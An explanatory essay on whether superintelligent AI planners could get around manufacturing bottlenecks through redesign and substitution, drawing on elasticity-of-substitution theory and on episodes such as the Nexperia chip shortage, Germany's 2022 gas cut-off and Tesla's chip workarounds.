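# Whether redesign and substitution by superintelligent planners could get around manufacturing bottlenecks

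## Weakest links, average inputs and the claim about redesign

Manufacturers combine many inputs to make one product, and a shortage of one necessary input can idle all the others. The input or step that limits total output is the *bottleneck*. A firm that cannot get more of the scarce input may still be able to substitute another input or redesign the product to need less of the scarce one. Engineers and economists have long studied how far such changes can go. The question is now also a point of dispute about AI, because some forecasts of very fast industrial growth after superintelligence assume that better design will make nearly every input replaceable.

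Honda halted its car plant at Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October 2025 because it lacked chips, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Honda halts production at Mexico plant amid chip shortage* (2025). Transport Topics reported that Honda also halved output at its factory in Canada. The missing chips came from Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. The Dutch government had taken control of the company, and China had retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. The chips were simple parts for things like brakes and electric windows, and they sold for fractions of a penny each, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post in November 2025. electrive's *Automotive industry warns of production disruptions amid semiconductor crisis* (2025) pointed out that one missing chip can prevent the assembly of a whole control unit or vehicle, so a part's price doesn't show how much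 depends on it.

A year later it was Fiat's turn. On 2 November 2026 its parent company, Stellantis, said that a shortage of one component for the control unit of its N3 GSE engine was slowing production of several models, according to Sky TG24's *Stellantis, possibili stop a Mirafiori e Pomigliano per componenti* (2026). The component is reportedly a chip, writes Calvarano (2026), in *Fiat Pandina e 500 Hybrid, produzione a rischio fino a dicembre*. Both the Pandina and the 500 Hybrid use the engine, so the shortage reached two assembly plants, Pomigliano d'Arco and Mirafiori. It also travelled backwards through the supply chain. More than 400 workers at Mirafiori who make gearboxes for these cars went on subsidised layoff for a week, since a car that nobody can finish needs no gearbox. (Not all of Mirafiori's idle time came from the chip. An earlier stoppage of two weeks, in October, was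 due to weak orders.)

Stellantis said it was looking for alternatives with the highest priority, while warning in the same statement of disruption through November and December. Suppose a *superintelligent planner* had been in charge, meaning an AI system far better than the best human engineers and managers that directs design and production across many firms. It might have redesigned the control unit around another chip within a day and kept the lines moving, or it might have had to wait for the same tests and deliveries as everyone else. The answer matters to anyone who expects an *industrial explosion*, meaning accelerating growth in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, as Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) and the scenario AI 2027 describe. Such an economy would need the supply of thousands of different inputs to grow together.

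### Recipes and ways around them

A *recipe* is the fixed list of inputs that one design or process needs per unit of output. The recipe for an engine control unit lists a circuit board, a housing, a microcontroller, and specific numbers and types of diodes and transistors. If one of those diodes runs out, the recipe doesn't include a substitute.

*Substitution* means using another part, material or process for the same function, such as a rival firm's diode in the same place on the board. *Redesign* means changing the product or process so that it needs less of the scarce input, or none, for instance by designing a new board that does the same work with half as many diodes. In practice, the two overlap. During the 2021 chip shortage, Tesla substituted chips it could buy for ones it couldn't, and redesigned its firmware so that its cars could run on them.

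Either way, the changed part, material or process has to pass *requalification*, the testing and approval required before it can be used in production. Someone also has to make enough of the substitute, which introduces a *lag*, the time between committing resources to new capacity and getting output from it. A rival chipmaker with a suitable diode but no spare capacity would still face this lag even if every carmaker approved the part tomorrow.

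### From the minimum rule to the elasticity of substitution

With only one recipe available, output follows the fixed-proportions rule, which economists also call the Leontief production function after Wassily Leontief:

Y = min(z₁/b₁, z₂/b₂, …, zₙ/bₙ)

Here Y is output, z₁ is the available quantity of input 1, and b₁ is the quantity of input 1 that the recipe requires per unit of output. The other inputs follow the same notation. Suppose a plant has enough engines, steel and labour for 1,000 cars. Each car needs 20 chips of one type, and the plant has 2,000 of them, so it can build 2,000/20 = 100 cars. Doubling the steel would not increase output, but a redesign that needs only 10 of these chips per car would raise it to 200. This is a *weakest-link constraint*, a production relation in which the scarcest necessary input limits output.

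At the other end is an *average-input constraint*, where output follows a weighted average of all inputs, so that a shortage of one costs little if its share is small. A single formula covers both, along with everything in between. It is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, here in a form that compares output with its normal level when one input runs short:

Y = [a·x^ρ + (1−a)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

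Y is now output and x is the supply of the scarce input, both as fractions of their normal levels. The weight a is that input's share of total cost in normal times. The term (1−a) stands for all the other inputs, which have no variable because their supply stays at its normal level of 1. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If σ is 0.5 and the price of chips rises 10% relative to other inputs, firms use roughly 5% fewer chips relative to those inputs. The exponent ρ is σ rewritten in a form that makes the algebra work.

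At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches x^a, a weighted geometric average. As σ approaches 0, ρ goes to minus infinity and the formula approaches the minimum rule.

Suppose an input with a 2% cost share falls to 10% of its normal supply, with all else unchanged. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so x^ρ is 10. Multiplying by the weight of 0.02 gives 0.2, and adding 0.98 for all the other inputs gives 1.18, so output is 1/1.18, or 85% of normal. At σ = 0.2, ρ is −4 and x^ρ is 10,000. The weighted term is then 200, far larger than the 0.98 for the other inputs. The fourth root of 200.98 is about 3.77, so output is 1/3.77, or 27% of normal. The table also shows the results for a milder shortage and a total one.

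| σ | Output with supply at 50% | Output with supply at 10% | Output with no supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 98.6% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 84.7% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 93.7% | 26.6% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0% |

A deep shortage reduces output most when σ is low. A planner who raised σ from 0.2 to 0.5 would save 58 percentage points of output, while raising it further to 1 would save only another 11. So modest flexibility would prevent much of the loss even if inputs were far from interchangeable, provided that some supply remains.

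The last column gives less reason for optimism. If σ is 1 or below, output falls to zero when an input does, however small that input's share. An industry can do without the input altogether only if σ is above 1. Claiming that AI will make copper unnecessary is therefore a much stronger claim than saying it will help industry cope with scarce copper.

Redesign can also raise output without changing σ. If engineers halve the amount of the scarce input that each product needs, the effect is the same as raising x from 10% to 20%. At σ = 0.2, that alone raises output from 27% to about 52%.

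A small cost share is poor evidence that an input is unimportant, because the share reflects normal times, when the input isn't scarce. If buyers pay for each input according to what a little more of it would add to output, the scarce input's share in the example stays at 2% when σ is 1, rises to 17% when σ is 0.5, and reaches more than 99% when σ is 0.2. The Stanford economist Chad Jones makes the same point in general terms in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), arguing that bottlenecks earn high returns because they are where the scarcity is. His examples include the failed O-ring seal of the space shuttle Challenger and the ASML machines that chip factories depend on. High returns are also a strong incentive to redesign, which supports the optimists' case.

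Writers on growth use "weak links" for more than one formula. In the models that *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) describes, output is the product of the inputs. If each input counts in full, one input at 10% gives 10% output, as under the minimum rule, but two inputs at 10% give 1%, where the minimum rule would still give 10%. Jones and Tonetti use the term more loosely, for any σ below 1 among tasks, which includes both the mild 85% case and the severe 27% one.

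### What the two sides disagree about

Optimists and sceptics can accept all of this algebra. They differ over σ, and over how fast it can rise.

Optimists expect design to raise σ quickly, because a superintelligent planner could examine far more alternative recipes than human engineers have time for and could change the plans of suppliers and customers together. Sceptics expect σ to stay low for many inputs, because tests cannot be rushed and some materials have unique properties. They can add that having plenty of one input does not make up for a lack of another. Jones observes that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

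In Jones's fastest scenario, economic growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, partly because its author expects automation to come earlier and partly because he disagrees with Jones about how tightly growth will be constrained. An older review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), found the bottleneck objection relatively weak. Even if regulation or a taste for human-made goods kept large parts of the economy from being automated, output could still grow enormously before those parts held it back. The review nonetheless gave explosive growth this century about even odds, assuming near-complete automation, and warned against high confidence. Its argument about bottlenecks, however, concerns work reserved for people. A missing part is a different kind of obstacle, because a car that needs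 a diode can't be finished without one, no matter how much the rest of the economy grows.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating σ as fixed, when it depends on how narrowly the input is defined and how much time is allowed. σ may be very high between Nexperia's diode and a rival's equivalent once both are approved, but it is close to zero between semiconductors as a class and everything else in a modern car. Time matters because suppliers often solder Nexperia's chips directly onto larger components. For the first weeks of a shortage, σ is therefore near zero even if catalogues list substitutes, and it rises as engineers test alternatives and factories start to make them. The CES formula doesn't include time, so anyone who quotes a value of σ for an economy run by superintelligent planners should say over what period it holds.

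The planner's own work also needs inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that human labour, computing power or data may become the bottleneck in AI research, depending on how complementary they are. Engineering design that relies on physical experiments could have the same problem.

### Existence, discovery and timing

Arguments about redesign often merge three questions:

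1. Does a substitute exist, given the laws of physics and the function that the part must perform?
2. Can anyone find it?
3. Can it be in production in time, before the shortage has done its damage?

Greater intelligence helps most directly with finding a substitute. It cannot create a material that chemistry rules out, and it can speed up production and testing only to the extent that the time is spent on thinking rather than on building and waiting.

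Substitutes clearly existed during the Nexperia shortage. The European carmakers' association ACEA said in October 2025 that the industry already bought the same types of chip from other firms, according to European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*. Finding substitutes was laborious but hardly a scientific problem. Nexperia's parts are easier to replace than microcontrollers, as S&P Global's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* explained, but its range is so broad that buyers would probably need different suppliers for the diodes, the transistors and the rest. A capable AI system could match parts to suppliers very quickly.

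The problem was timing. ACEA expected that approving new suppliers and building up their production would take several months, while stocks of Nexperia chips would last only a few weeks. A source in the parts industry told Reuters that testing and approvals at the German supplier Hella could take up to a year. A Nexperia spokesperson said one reason was that parts that seem identical can perform differently in a vehicle. Nexperia's own shipments started to resume before new suppliers could have replaced them. SemiMedia reported that Honda's North American plants began returning to normal in late November, after those shipments had started to resume.

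An optimist can fairly argue that these months reflect how people organised the work, and that a good planner would have started earlier. One European carmaker told Reuters that it did not normally prepare alternatives for Nexperia's chips because they seemed cheap and plentiful. Hella switched to second sources it had already qualified where it could, and Toyota has its suppliers hold several months' stock of chips, a policy dating from the 2011 earthquake. A plant with six months of stock can keep running through a five-month requalification. But somebody has to pay for the stock and the advance testing across thousands of parts, and guess which parts will run short.

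How much a delay matters also depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows. A substitute that arrives twelve months late is a minor problem in an economy that grows by 2% a year, but it would mean losing a whole doubling if robots and factories could double in about a year.

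## How a choice of designs makes inputs replaceable, and how long it takes

The best theoretical case for the optimists accepts the sceptics' premise that each design needs its inputs in fixed proportions. A producer with several designs can still shift production towards whichever needs least of the scarce input. With enough designs to choose from, this works almost as well as replacing one input with another directly.

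Take a product with two designs. Design A needs 1 unit of a scarce input and 1 unit of capital (machines and buildings) per unit of output. Design B needs only 0.25 of the scarce input, but 1.6 of capital. The producer has 130 units of capital, and the supply of the scarce input falls from 100 to 40. With A alone, output falls from 100 to 40, and 90 units of capital stand idle. With both designs, the best plan uses up both inputs. If a is the amount made with A and b the amount made with B, then:

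a + 0.25b = 40 (scarce input)

a + 1.6b = 130 (capital)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 1.35b = 90. So b is about 66.7, a is about 23.3, and total output is 90.

| Supply of scarce input | Output with A alone | Output with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 117 |
| 40 | 40 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 |

Part of the recovery comes from spare capital, since A never used more than 100 of the 130 units. With only 100 units, the producer's best mix would give 73 rather than 90, which is still far more than 40.

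The flexibility ends when supply falls to about 20, because the producer is then making everything with B. Below that, output falls in proportion to the scarce input, as it did with A. A third design that needed even less of the input would extend the range. Whether the whole relation becomes flexible depends on how many such designs exist and how little of the input the best one needs.

### From two designs to thousands

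In 1955, the economist Hendrik Houthakker gave the first general explanation of how a choice of designs makes inputs replaceable, in an article called *The Pareto Distribution and the Cobb–Douglas Production Function in Activity Analysis*. He imagined an industry of many small plants, each with a fixed capacity and a fixed requirement of each input per unit of output. When an input becomes expensive, the plants that use a lot of it can't cover their costs, so they close, while those that use less keep running. The industry then uses less of the expensive input per unit of output, even though no plant has changed how it produces.

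How much less depends on how capacity is spread across recipes. Houthakker assumed a Pareto distribution, which follows a power law. If the capacity of plants that need a₁ of input 1 and a₂ of input 2 is proportional to a₁^(α₁−1) · a₂^(α₂−1), then the industry's output is proportional to

X₁^(α₁/(1+α₁+α₂)) · X₂^(α₂/(1+α₁+α₂))

where X₁ and X₂ are the total amounts of the two inputs. This is a Cobb–Douglas function, the economists' name for the weighted geometric average, and its σ is 1. (The exponents add up to less than 1 because the stock of plants is fixed, so extra inputs have to go to worse plants.)

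Fifty years later Chad Jones, who now stresses bottlenecks, replaced the plants with ideas in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005). Each idea is a way of producing that combines inputs in fixed or nearly fixed proportions, and the producer uses the best one for the inputs it has. Jones wrote about capital and labour, but the argument works equally well for a scarce input S and capital K. Design i produces min(sᵢS, kᵢK), where sᵢ and kᵢ are its output per unit of S and K. For design B above, s is 4 and k is 0.625.

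Suppose the chance that a design's s exceeds some level is proportional to that level raised to the power −α, the chance for k follows the same rule with β, and the two are independent. The result then takes four steps:

1. Design i produces more than y only if sᵢ is above y/S and kᵢ is above y/K.
2. Multiplying the two chances gives C · S^α · K^β · y^−(α+β), where C is a constant.
3. Among N designs, the best one produces roughly the y at which N times this chance equals 1, since about one design in the whole set gets that far.
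4. Solving for y gives Y ≈ (C·N)^(1/(α+β)) · S^(α/(α+β)) · K^(β/(α+β)).

Again σ is 1, although each individual design has a σ of 0. This follows from the Pareto assumption. If S halves, a design must produce twice as much from each unit of S to maintain output, and the set of designs that qualify shrinks by the same proportion whether S was plentiful or almost gone. There is always a design that uses even less S, and the capital required rises smoothly.

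This result strongly supports the optimists' case, because when σ is 1, even a deep shortage of a cheap input reduces output only a little. Growth theorists use the same value as a compromise. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, adopt it for natural resources because they think a hard limit is unlikely to bind soon, but that assuming no drag at all is optimistic.

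### How much depends on the distribution

The Pareto assumption implies that designs exist that need arbitrarily little of any input, but for many inputs this is physically impossible. A tonne of ammonia contains about 180 kilograms of hydrogen, whatever process makes it. Once a producer reaches such a minimum, σ for that product is zero, and the only way around the limit is to use a different product.

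Thinner tails make inputs harder to replace even without a floor. Jakub Growiec showed that if the efficiencies come from independent Weibull distributions instead, the result is a CES function. With the same shape parameter k for both inputs, σ is 1/(1+k), which is always below 1. A k of 1 gives 0.5 and a k of 4 gives 0.2, the mild and severe cases from the earlier table. So the share of designs that need very little of an input can affect whether lacking it is a nuisance or a disaster, and nobody has measured that share.

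The assumption that the two efficiencies are independent is just as fragile. In *A new class of production functions* (2008), Growiec lets them depend on each other and gets a wider family of functions that includes both Cobb–Douglas and CES. He finds that even very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn the Cobb–Douglas result. Such dependence is common in engineering, where a design that saves on one material often does so by using more of another.

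A superintelligent planner could examine many more designs, which means a larger N in the formula. But N appears only in the factor at the front, so once the menu is large, enlarging it raises output at every level of supply without changing σ. The size of the gain depends on the tail. If α+β is 5, examining a billion designs instead of a million multiplies output by about 4. With Weibull tails, the gain depends on the logarithm of N, and the same increase multiplies output by 1.5 if k is 1 and by only 1.1 if k is 4. Search raises σ mainly when the menu is short, as when design B is added to design A. Many real products probably have short menus, because nobody has bothered to develop a second design for a cheap part.

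The search also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Suppose half of all designs use a given input at least twice as efficiently as the worst design does. If these efficiencies are independent across inputs, only about one design in a million meets that standard for 20 inputs at once. Engineers avoid most of this difficulty by changing one module at a time, which works as long as the change doesn't disturb the rest of the product.

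### Adding a delay

Neither model includes time. Houthakker's thrifty plants already have staff and machinery, and Jones's producer can use the best idea as soon as it appears in the set. Suppose instead that design B needs nine months of approval. Output then stays at 40 for nine months before rising to 90, so it averages 52.5 over the first year. An estimate of σ from the first nine months would be zero, while a comparison of the years before and after would show a fairly flexible producer.

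Even after approval, the producer in the example may have to wait for new machines. To raise output to 90, it has to move about 77 units of capital from A to B. If A's machines can't make B, and only the 30 units that used to stand idle can be fitted out for it, output reaches just 54 until someone builds new machines.

### What economists have measured

The best evidence on the first months comes from the earthquake and tsunami in Japan on 11 March 2011. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) used confidential US Census data to follow factories in the United States that depended on Japanese parts. The US affiliates of Japanese companies were the most exposed, with inputs from Japan making up nearly 22% of their costs, against 1% at other firms. Because the disaster was sudden and unrelated to American demand, the economists could treat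 the missing parts as the cause of what followed.

Monthly output figures for individual firms don't exist, so each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico served as a stand-in. These exports fell roughly one for one with imported inputs, without a lag. This alone doesn't prove that σ was near zero, because a firm that could freely cut its workforce and other purchases would shrink in proportion whatever its σ. But the firms kept most of their workers, so people and machines were available and still couldn't make up for the missing parts. Separate data on car plants supported the use of exports as a stand-in. Japanese carmakers' production in the United States was almost 60% below trend in May 2011 and didn't return to normal until September.

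Boehm and colleagues then estimated σ by working out each firm's normal input mix from the six months before the disaster and finding the values that best explained its output in the six months from April. For the Japanese affiliates, σ was 0.2 between Japanese materials and all other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and capital and labour. Other firms that bought from Japan were somewhat more flexible, with values between 0.42 and 0.62 across materials. The economists suspect that the affiliates were so rigid because they bought specialised parts from their own parent companies.

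These figures may understate what the firms could have done. Everyone expected the Japanese suppliers to come back, so the firms had little reason to pay for a redesign that would be ready only after the shortage ended. They would have had a much stronger reason to redesign if the loss had been permanent.

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, looked at a wider range of firms. They identified listed companies with headquarters in counties affected by 41 major natural disasters in the United States since 1978, then tracked the sales of those companies' customers elsewhere. They left out pairs with headquarters within 300 miles of each other, to exclude customers that the disaster might have hit directly. They also checked that firms that had bought from the supplier at other times, but not when the disaster struck,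 were unaffected.

Customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of about 10%, even though the suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their costs. The suppliers' sales growth dropped by about 5 points in the worst quarters. If inputs affected output only in proportion to their share of costs, that drop would have taken roughly 0.1 of a point off the customers' growth. The customers didn't make up the lost sales afterwards. For every dollar of sales that the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40.

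The drop came almost entirely from inputs that are hard to replace. When the supplier was in an industry that makes mostly differentiated goods, the customer's growth fell by 4 to 5 points. When the supplier made standardised goods, which trade on exchanges or at published prices, it fell by about 0.2 points. Measuring specificity by the supplier's research spending or patents gave a similar but less sharp contrast. This fits the choice-of-designs argument quite well, since alternatives to standardised goods already exist, while a part developed for one customer has to be developed again.

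Buyers adjust much more over several years. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm et al., 2023) estimates that the elasticity of imports to tariff changes is about 0.8 after one year and about 2 after seven to ten years. The long-run figure is still well below the 3 to 7 that conventional methods give.

The most encouraging long-run estimate for optimists comes from India, which made sharp, lasting tariff cuts in the early 1990s that varied across goods. In *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, Peter and Ruane (2022) used these cuts to measure how manufacturing plants changed their purchases when relative prices changed permanently. They found that σ between eight broad categories of materials was well above 1, and an earlier version of the paper put it at 4.3. A retitled version, *Intermediate Input Substitutability*, again reports much lower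 values for shorter periods or temporary price changes.

In principle, that is high enough for an industry to do without an input. It is less clear whether the finding applies to a missing part, because the Indian plants faced price changes while every material remained on sale. A plant can also alter its mix of materials by changing what it makes, such as moving from steel to plastic furniture, which doesn't help someone who needs the original product. Peter and Ruane also found values below 1 for substitution between energy, materials and services, even in the long run.

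Energy has the longest record. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) fitted a CES function to data for the whole US economy, with energy as one input and a bundle of capital and labour as the other. The function fits the data only if σ is very low in the short run. With σ that low, output can grow faster than energy use only if each unit of energy produces more, so they could infer how fast energy-saving technology improved each year. That improvement sped up sharply when the oil shocks hit in the 1970s, and they conclude that energy is quite replaceable over the long run.

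This is redesign at the scale of a whole economy, and it took decades. At an illustrative rate of 2.5% a year, halving the energy needed per unit of output takes 28 years. The inferred improvement also includes changes other than engineering, such as a shift from steelmaking towards services. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, found that progress in saving energy and progress in saving capital and labour tended to move in opposite directions over the medium run. One explanation is that engineers who work on one problem aren't available for the other. A superintelligent planner would ease that shortage of engineers more than any other limit discussed here.

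| Inputs compared | Period | σ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials against capital and labour, Japanese-owned firms | 6 months | 0.03 | Boehm and colleagues |
| Japanese against other materials, Japanese-owned firms | 6 months | 0.2 | Boehm and colleagues |
| Japanese against other materials, other firms | 6 months | 0.42–0.62 | Boehm and colleagues |
| Energy against capital and labour, US economy | Short run | Very low | Hassler and colleagues |
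| Energy, materials and services, Indian plants | Long run | Below 1 | Peter and Ruane |
| Eight categories of materials, Indian plants | Long run | Well above 1 | Peter and Ruane |

The rows cover different inputs, countries and kinds of shock as well as different lengths of time, so a single curve drawn through them would be misleading. Still, σ rises as buyers get more time in all the studies that compare horizons directly, which cover trade, Indian plants and American energy use. All of them also describe economies in which human engineers did the redesigning at human speed.

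### Germany without Russian gas

In 2022 the argument about σ became political. Russia had supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports before it invaded Ukraine in February, and Germans debated whether to stop buying Russian gas. *What if?*, published in March by Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors, forecast that losing Russian energy would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of GDP in the short run, less than the pandemic had cost in 2020.

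Industry leaders thought this was absurd. Martin Brudermüller, then head of the chemical company BASF, warned that an embargo could destroy the whole economy. BASF said that its main site at Ludwigshafen would have to shut down completely if gas supply fell below half of its maximum requirement. That is a clear weakest-link constraint, and the chemicals made there go into thousands of other products. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said that the mathematical models didn't really work and that relying on them was irresponsible. Some economists were also pessimistic. Tom Krebs of the University of Mannheim estimated that lost production would cut GDP by 3% to 8%, and that falling demand could raise the total loss to as much as 12%.

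The CES formula shows why sensible people could disagree so widely. Suppose gas has a cost share of 1% and its supply falls by 30%. Output falls by 0.8% if σ is 0.2, 2.3% if it is 0.1, 11% if it is 0.05, and the full 30% if it is 0. People would ordinarily describe all of these values as "almost no substitution", and most of the public disagreement falls within the range between 0.05 and 0.1.

Bachmann and his co-authors had reason to expect more flexibility than any plant manager could see, because a manager knows the recipe of only one plant. Across the economy, plants that use a lot of gas can shrink while others carry on, and customers can buy gas-intensive products abroad. This is Houthakker's mechanism with foreign plants included.

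Germany never imposed the embargo, but Russia cut deliveries through the Nord Stream pipeline in steps from June and stopped them around the beginning of September. The German economy went through a mild recession over the winter rather than the predicted collapse. Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann reviewed the outcome in *The Power of Substitution* (2023) and found that gas consumption fell by about 20% overall, by 26% in industry and by 17% among households. They argue that an earlier cut-off, in April 2022, would have been manageable too, since gas storage was still nearly two-thirds full when the winter ended. Moll and Schularick had both worked on the original forecast, so they were assessing their own work, but nobody disputes that the economy avoided a collapse.

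Redesign seems to have played only a small part in Germany's adjustment, which relied mostly on more gas from elsewhere. If Russia's share was 55% and consumption fell by 20%, lower consumption covered a little over a third of the gap. Norway, the Netherlands and shipments of liquefied gas through neighbouring countries' ports covered most of the rest. This estimate is rough because it ignores storage and the gas that Germany passes on to its neighbours. Norwegian gas is the same input from another seller, so a German factory can use it without redesigning anything.

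The mild winter explains only part of the savings. After correcting for temperature, Oliver Ruhnau and colleagues found in *Natural gas savings in Germany during the 2022 energy crisis* (2023) that gas consumption in the second half of 2022 was 23% lower than expected. Much of that drop came from lower demand, such as households turning down their heating, rather than from replacing gas with something else.

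Industry's 26% saving is harder to divide up. Some plants switched their boilers from gas to oil, which is substitution in the full sense. Others made less, and output in the energy-intensive industries fell by about a fifth during 2022. Their customers often bought the same goods from abroad. BASF, for example, cut its ammonia production and bought some of what it needed from outside suppliers. The economists Matthias Mertens and Steffen Müller estimated in 2022 that German industry could save about a quarter of its gas by importing the most gas-intensive products, and lose less than 3% of its sales. New processes that need less gas probably contributed least, since a new furnace takes longer than one winter to order and install.

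So the optimists about Germany were right about the size of the loss, and right that σ can be above zero for the country even if it is zero in each plant. BASF's claim about Ludwigshafen wasn't tested, because the site's supply never fell that far. The costs are still disputed. Krebs and Isabella Weber have argued that Germany's loss, measured against the growth forecast before the crisis, was comparable to those of 2008 and 2020.

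The German case is also hard to apply to an industrial explosion, because Germany coped mainly by buying from others. Europe outbid poorer countries for liquefied gas, and Pakistan and Bangladesh had power cuts as a result. One country can replace a missing input with imports as long as the rest of the world has some to sell. If automated factories everywhere are expanding at once and all need the same input, there is no outside seller, and the only options are to find new supply, use less, or switch to a production method that doesn't need it.

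## Redesigning electronics around missing chips

Germany got through 2022 largely by buying gas from other sellers, but carmakers could not do the same for many of the chips they lacked in 2021. A given microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip that runs a car's windows, brakes or charging, usually comes from only one company. When that company ran out, its customers had to wait or redesign the car's electronics to work without that chip.

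Tesla did a good deal of redesigning around missing chips in 2021. According to Tesla's *Q2 2021 Update* (2021), its engineers were designing, developing and validating 19 new variants of controllers, the circuit boards that run the car's various functions. Elon Musk, the chief executive, told investors in Tesla's *TSLA Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) that the company had switched to alternative chips and written new firmware, the software stored in a device's own memory, "in a matter of weeks". Tesla built 206,421 cars that quarter, a record at the time and 14% more than in the previous quarter.

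Both figures are easy to overinterpret. The 19 variants were still in progress, and Utility Dive (2021) pointed out that Tesla didn't disclose how many substitute chips it had used. The "weeks" refer only to the firmware, and Musk described a longer effort that also involved finding the chips, integrating them with the vehicle and testing the result.

### Replacing a microcontroller

Tesla hasn't published its procedure, but the way these chips work largely dictates the steps:

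1. Find an available chip. Engineers list what the old chip does: how much memory its program needs, how many sensors it reads, which of the car's data networks it uses, how much heat it must survive. Then they look for another chip that can do all of this and that somebody can deliver in the tens of thousands.
2. Match the pins and peripherals. Pins are the chip's metal contacts. Peripherals are its built-in circuits, such as the timers that control a motor or the converters that turn a sensor's voltage into a number. A close relative from the same manufacturer may have the same pins in the same places. A rival's chip rarely does, and it may run on 3.3 volts where the old one ran on 5.
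3. Change the board. If the pins differ, engineers redraw the circuit board, perhaps with a new power supply, and order prototypes. If the pins match, they can often skip this step, so they look for relatives first.
4. Port the drivers. Drivers are the bottom layer of the firmware, which controls the peripherals by writing to specific memory addresses. Those addresses differ between chips, so programmers have to rewrite this layer. The layers above it, which decide things like how much to assist the steering, can stay mostly the same if the original programmers kept them separate. Often they didn't.
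5. Test timing and safety functions. The new controller must react quickly enough, and it must fail safely. Engineers cut sensor wires and corrupt the memory on purpose to check that it does.
6. Approve the new unit. It has to pass tests for heat, vibration and electrical noise, and then work in a complete vehicle.
7. Build it. The factory needs the new boards, new test equipment and a way to load the right firmware into each version. The carmaker then has to maintain every version for as long as the cars are on the road.

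Timing faults can be hard to spot because the program still gives the right answers, but late. Suppose a motor controller must finish its calculations every 100 microseconds. On the old chip, the main calculation takes 60 microseconds and other urgent jobs take up to 15, for a total of 75. A substitute that runs at 70% of the speed would need up to 75/0.7, or about 107 microseconds. It would miss the deadline only when all the urgent jobs arrive together, so it could easily pass a short test. Programmers would then have to make the code faster, or go back to the first step and look for a different chip.

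In the previous section's two-design example, design B already existed when the scarce input ran short, but Tesla was writing its design B during the shortage.

### Why other carmakers were slower

Tesla could do this partly because it owned the code. Its programmers could adapt it to whatever chips were on sale, while larger carmakers depended on outside suppliers for much of their software, according to the New York Times' *Why Tesla soared as other automakers struggled to make cars* (2022).

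Traditionally, the carmaker writes a specification and a supplier such as Bosch or Continental delivers a closed control unit, with the chip, board and firmware already inside. The supplier normally keeps the source code, the version of the program that people can read and edit. The carmaker's engineers can test the unit, but they can't realistically move its program to another chip. They have to ask the supplier, which may have the same request from several other customers, and each customer then has to test the changed unit in its own cars. The New York Times reported that many carmakers also left suppliers to deal with the chip manufacturers, and had little bargaining power when the chip shortage came.

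Tesla also had less to change. Two models made up nearly all of its sales. Phil Amsrud, a chip analyst at IHS Markit, told the New York Times that Tesla had "fewer boxes", because a few central computers did work that other carmakers spread over many units. A company with ten times as many controllers would need many more engineers to respond as quickly, even if it owned all the source code.

None of these obstacles is physical, which is the strongest point in the optimists' favour. A superintelligent planner that directed carmakers and suppliers together would have every firm's source code and wouldn't have to wait for a supplier's engineers to be free. Carmakers have been moving in that direction without such a planner. Markus Schäfer, then in charge of procurement at Mercedes, said in January 2022 that the company would write its own software and use standardised chips in future models,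 "Not 1,000 different chips".

It is harder to say how much redesign helped Tesla. The company sold 936,000 cars in 2021, 87% more than the year before, while Ford, General Motors (GM) and Stellantis all sold fewer. But Tesla was already growing fast, and its new Shanghai factory was still increasing output. It also seems to have forecast demand better. Other carmakers hadn't ordered enough chips because they didn't expect sales to recover from the pandemic so quickly.

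The share of output lost is a fairer measure than growth. In October 2021 the investment firm Wedbush estimated that Tesla would lose 40,000 sales that year to the chip shortage (Axios, 2021), about 4% of what it would otherwise have sold. S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is mostly over for the auto industry* (2023) puts the whole industry's loss at more than 9.5 million vehicles. World production was roughly 77 million, so the industry lost about 11%. The two estimates use different methods, and the gap between them partly reflects Tesla's better ordering. Still, the gap suggests that a carmaker that controls its own electronics could avoid more than half of the average loss, though not all of it.

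### Cars with parts left out

To keep cars shipping during the 2021 chip shortage, Tesla removed one of the two electronic control units from the steering racks of some Model 3 and Model Y cars built in China, according to a CNBC report relayed by Euronews (2022). CNBC cited two employees and internal correspondence. The change affected tens of thousands of cars and helped Tesla meet its fourth-quarter sales goals. Tesla decided not to tell buyers because the unit was a backup that the cars' existing driver-assistance features didn't need.

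If Tesla later upgraded the cars to a higher level of automated driving, owners would probably have to visit a service centre to have the missing steering control unit fitted, according to Loveday (2022) in *Tesla Removes Unnecessary Steering Control Unit In China*. Tesla also dropped lumbar support for the front passenger and shipped some cars without all their USB ports, according to Stumpf (2022) in *Tesla Quietly Removed Steering Components From New Cars Over Chip Shortage*.

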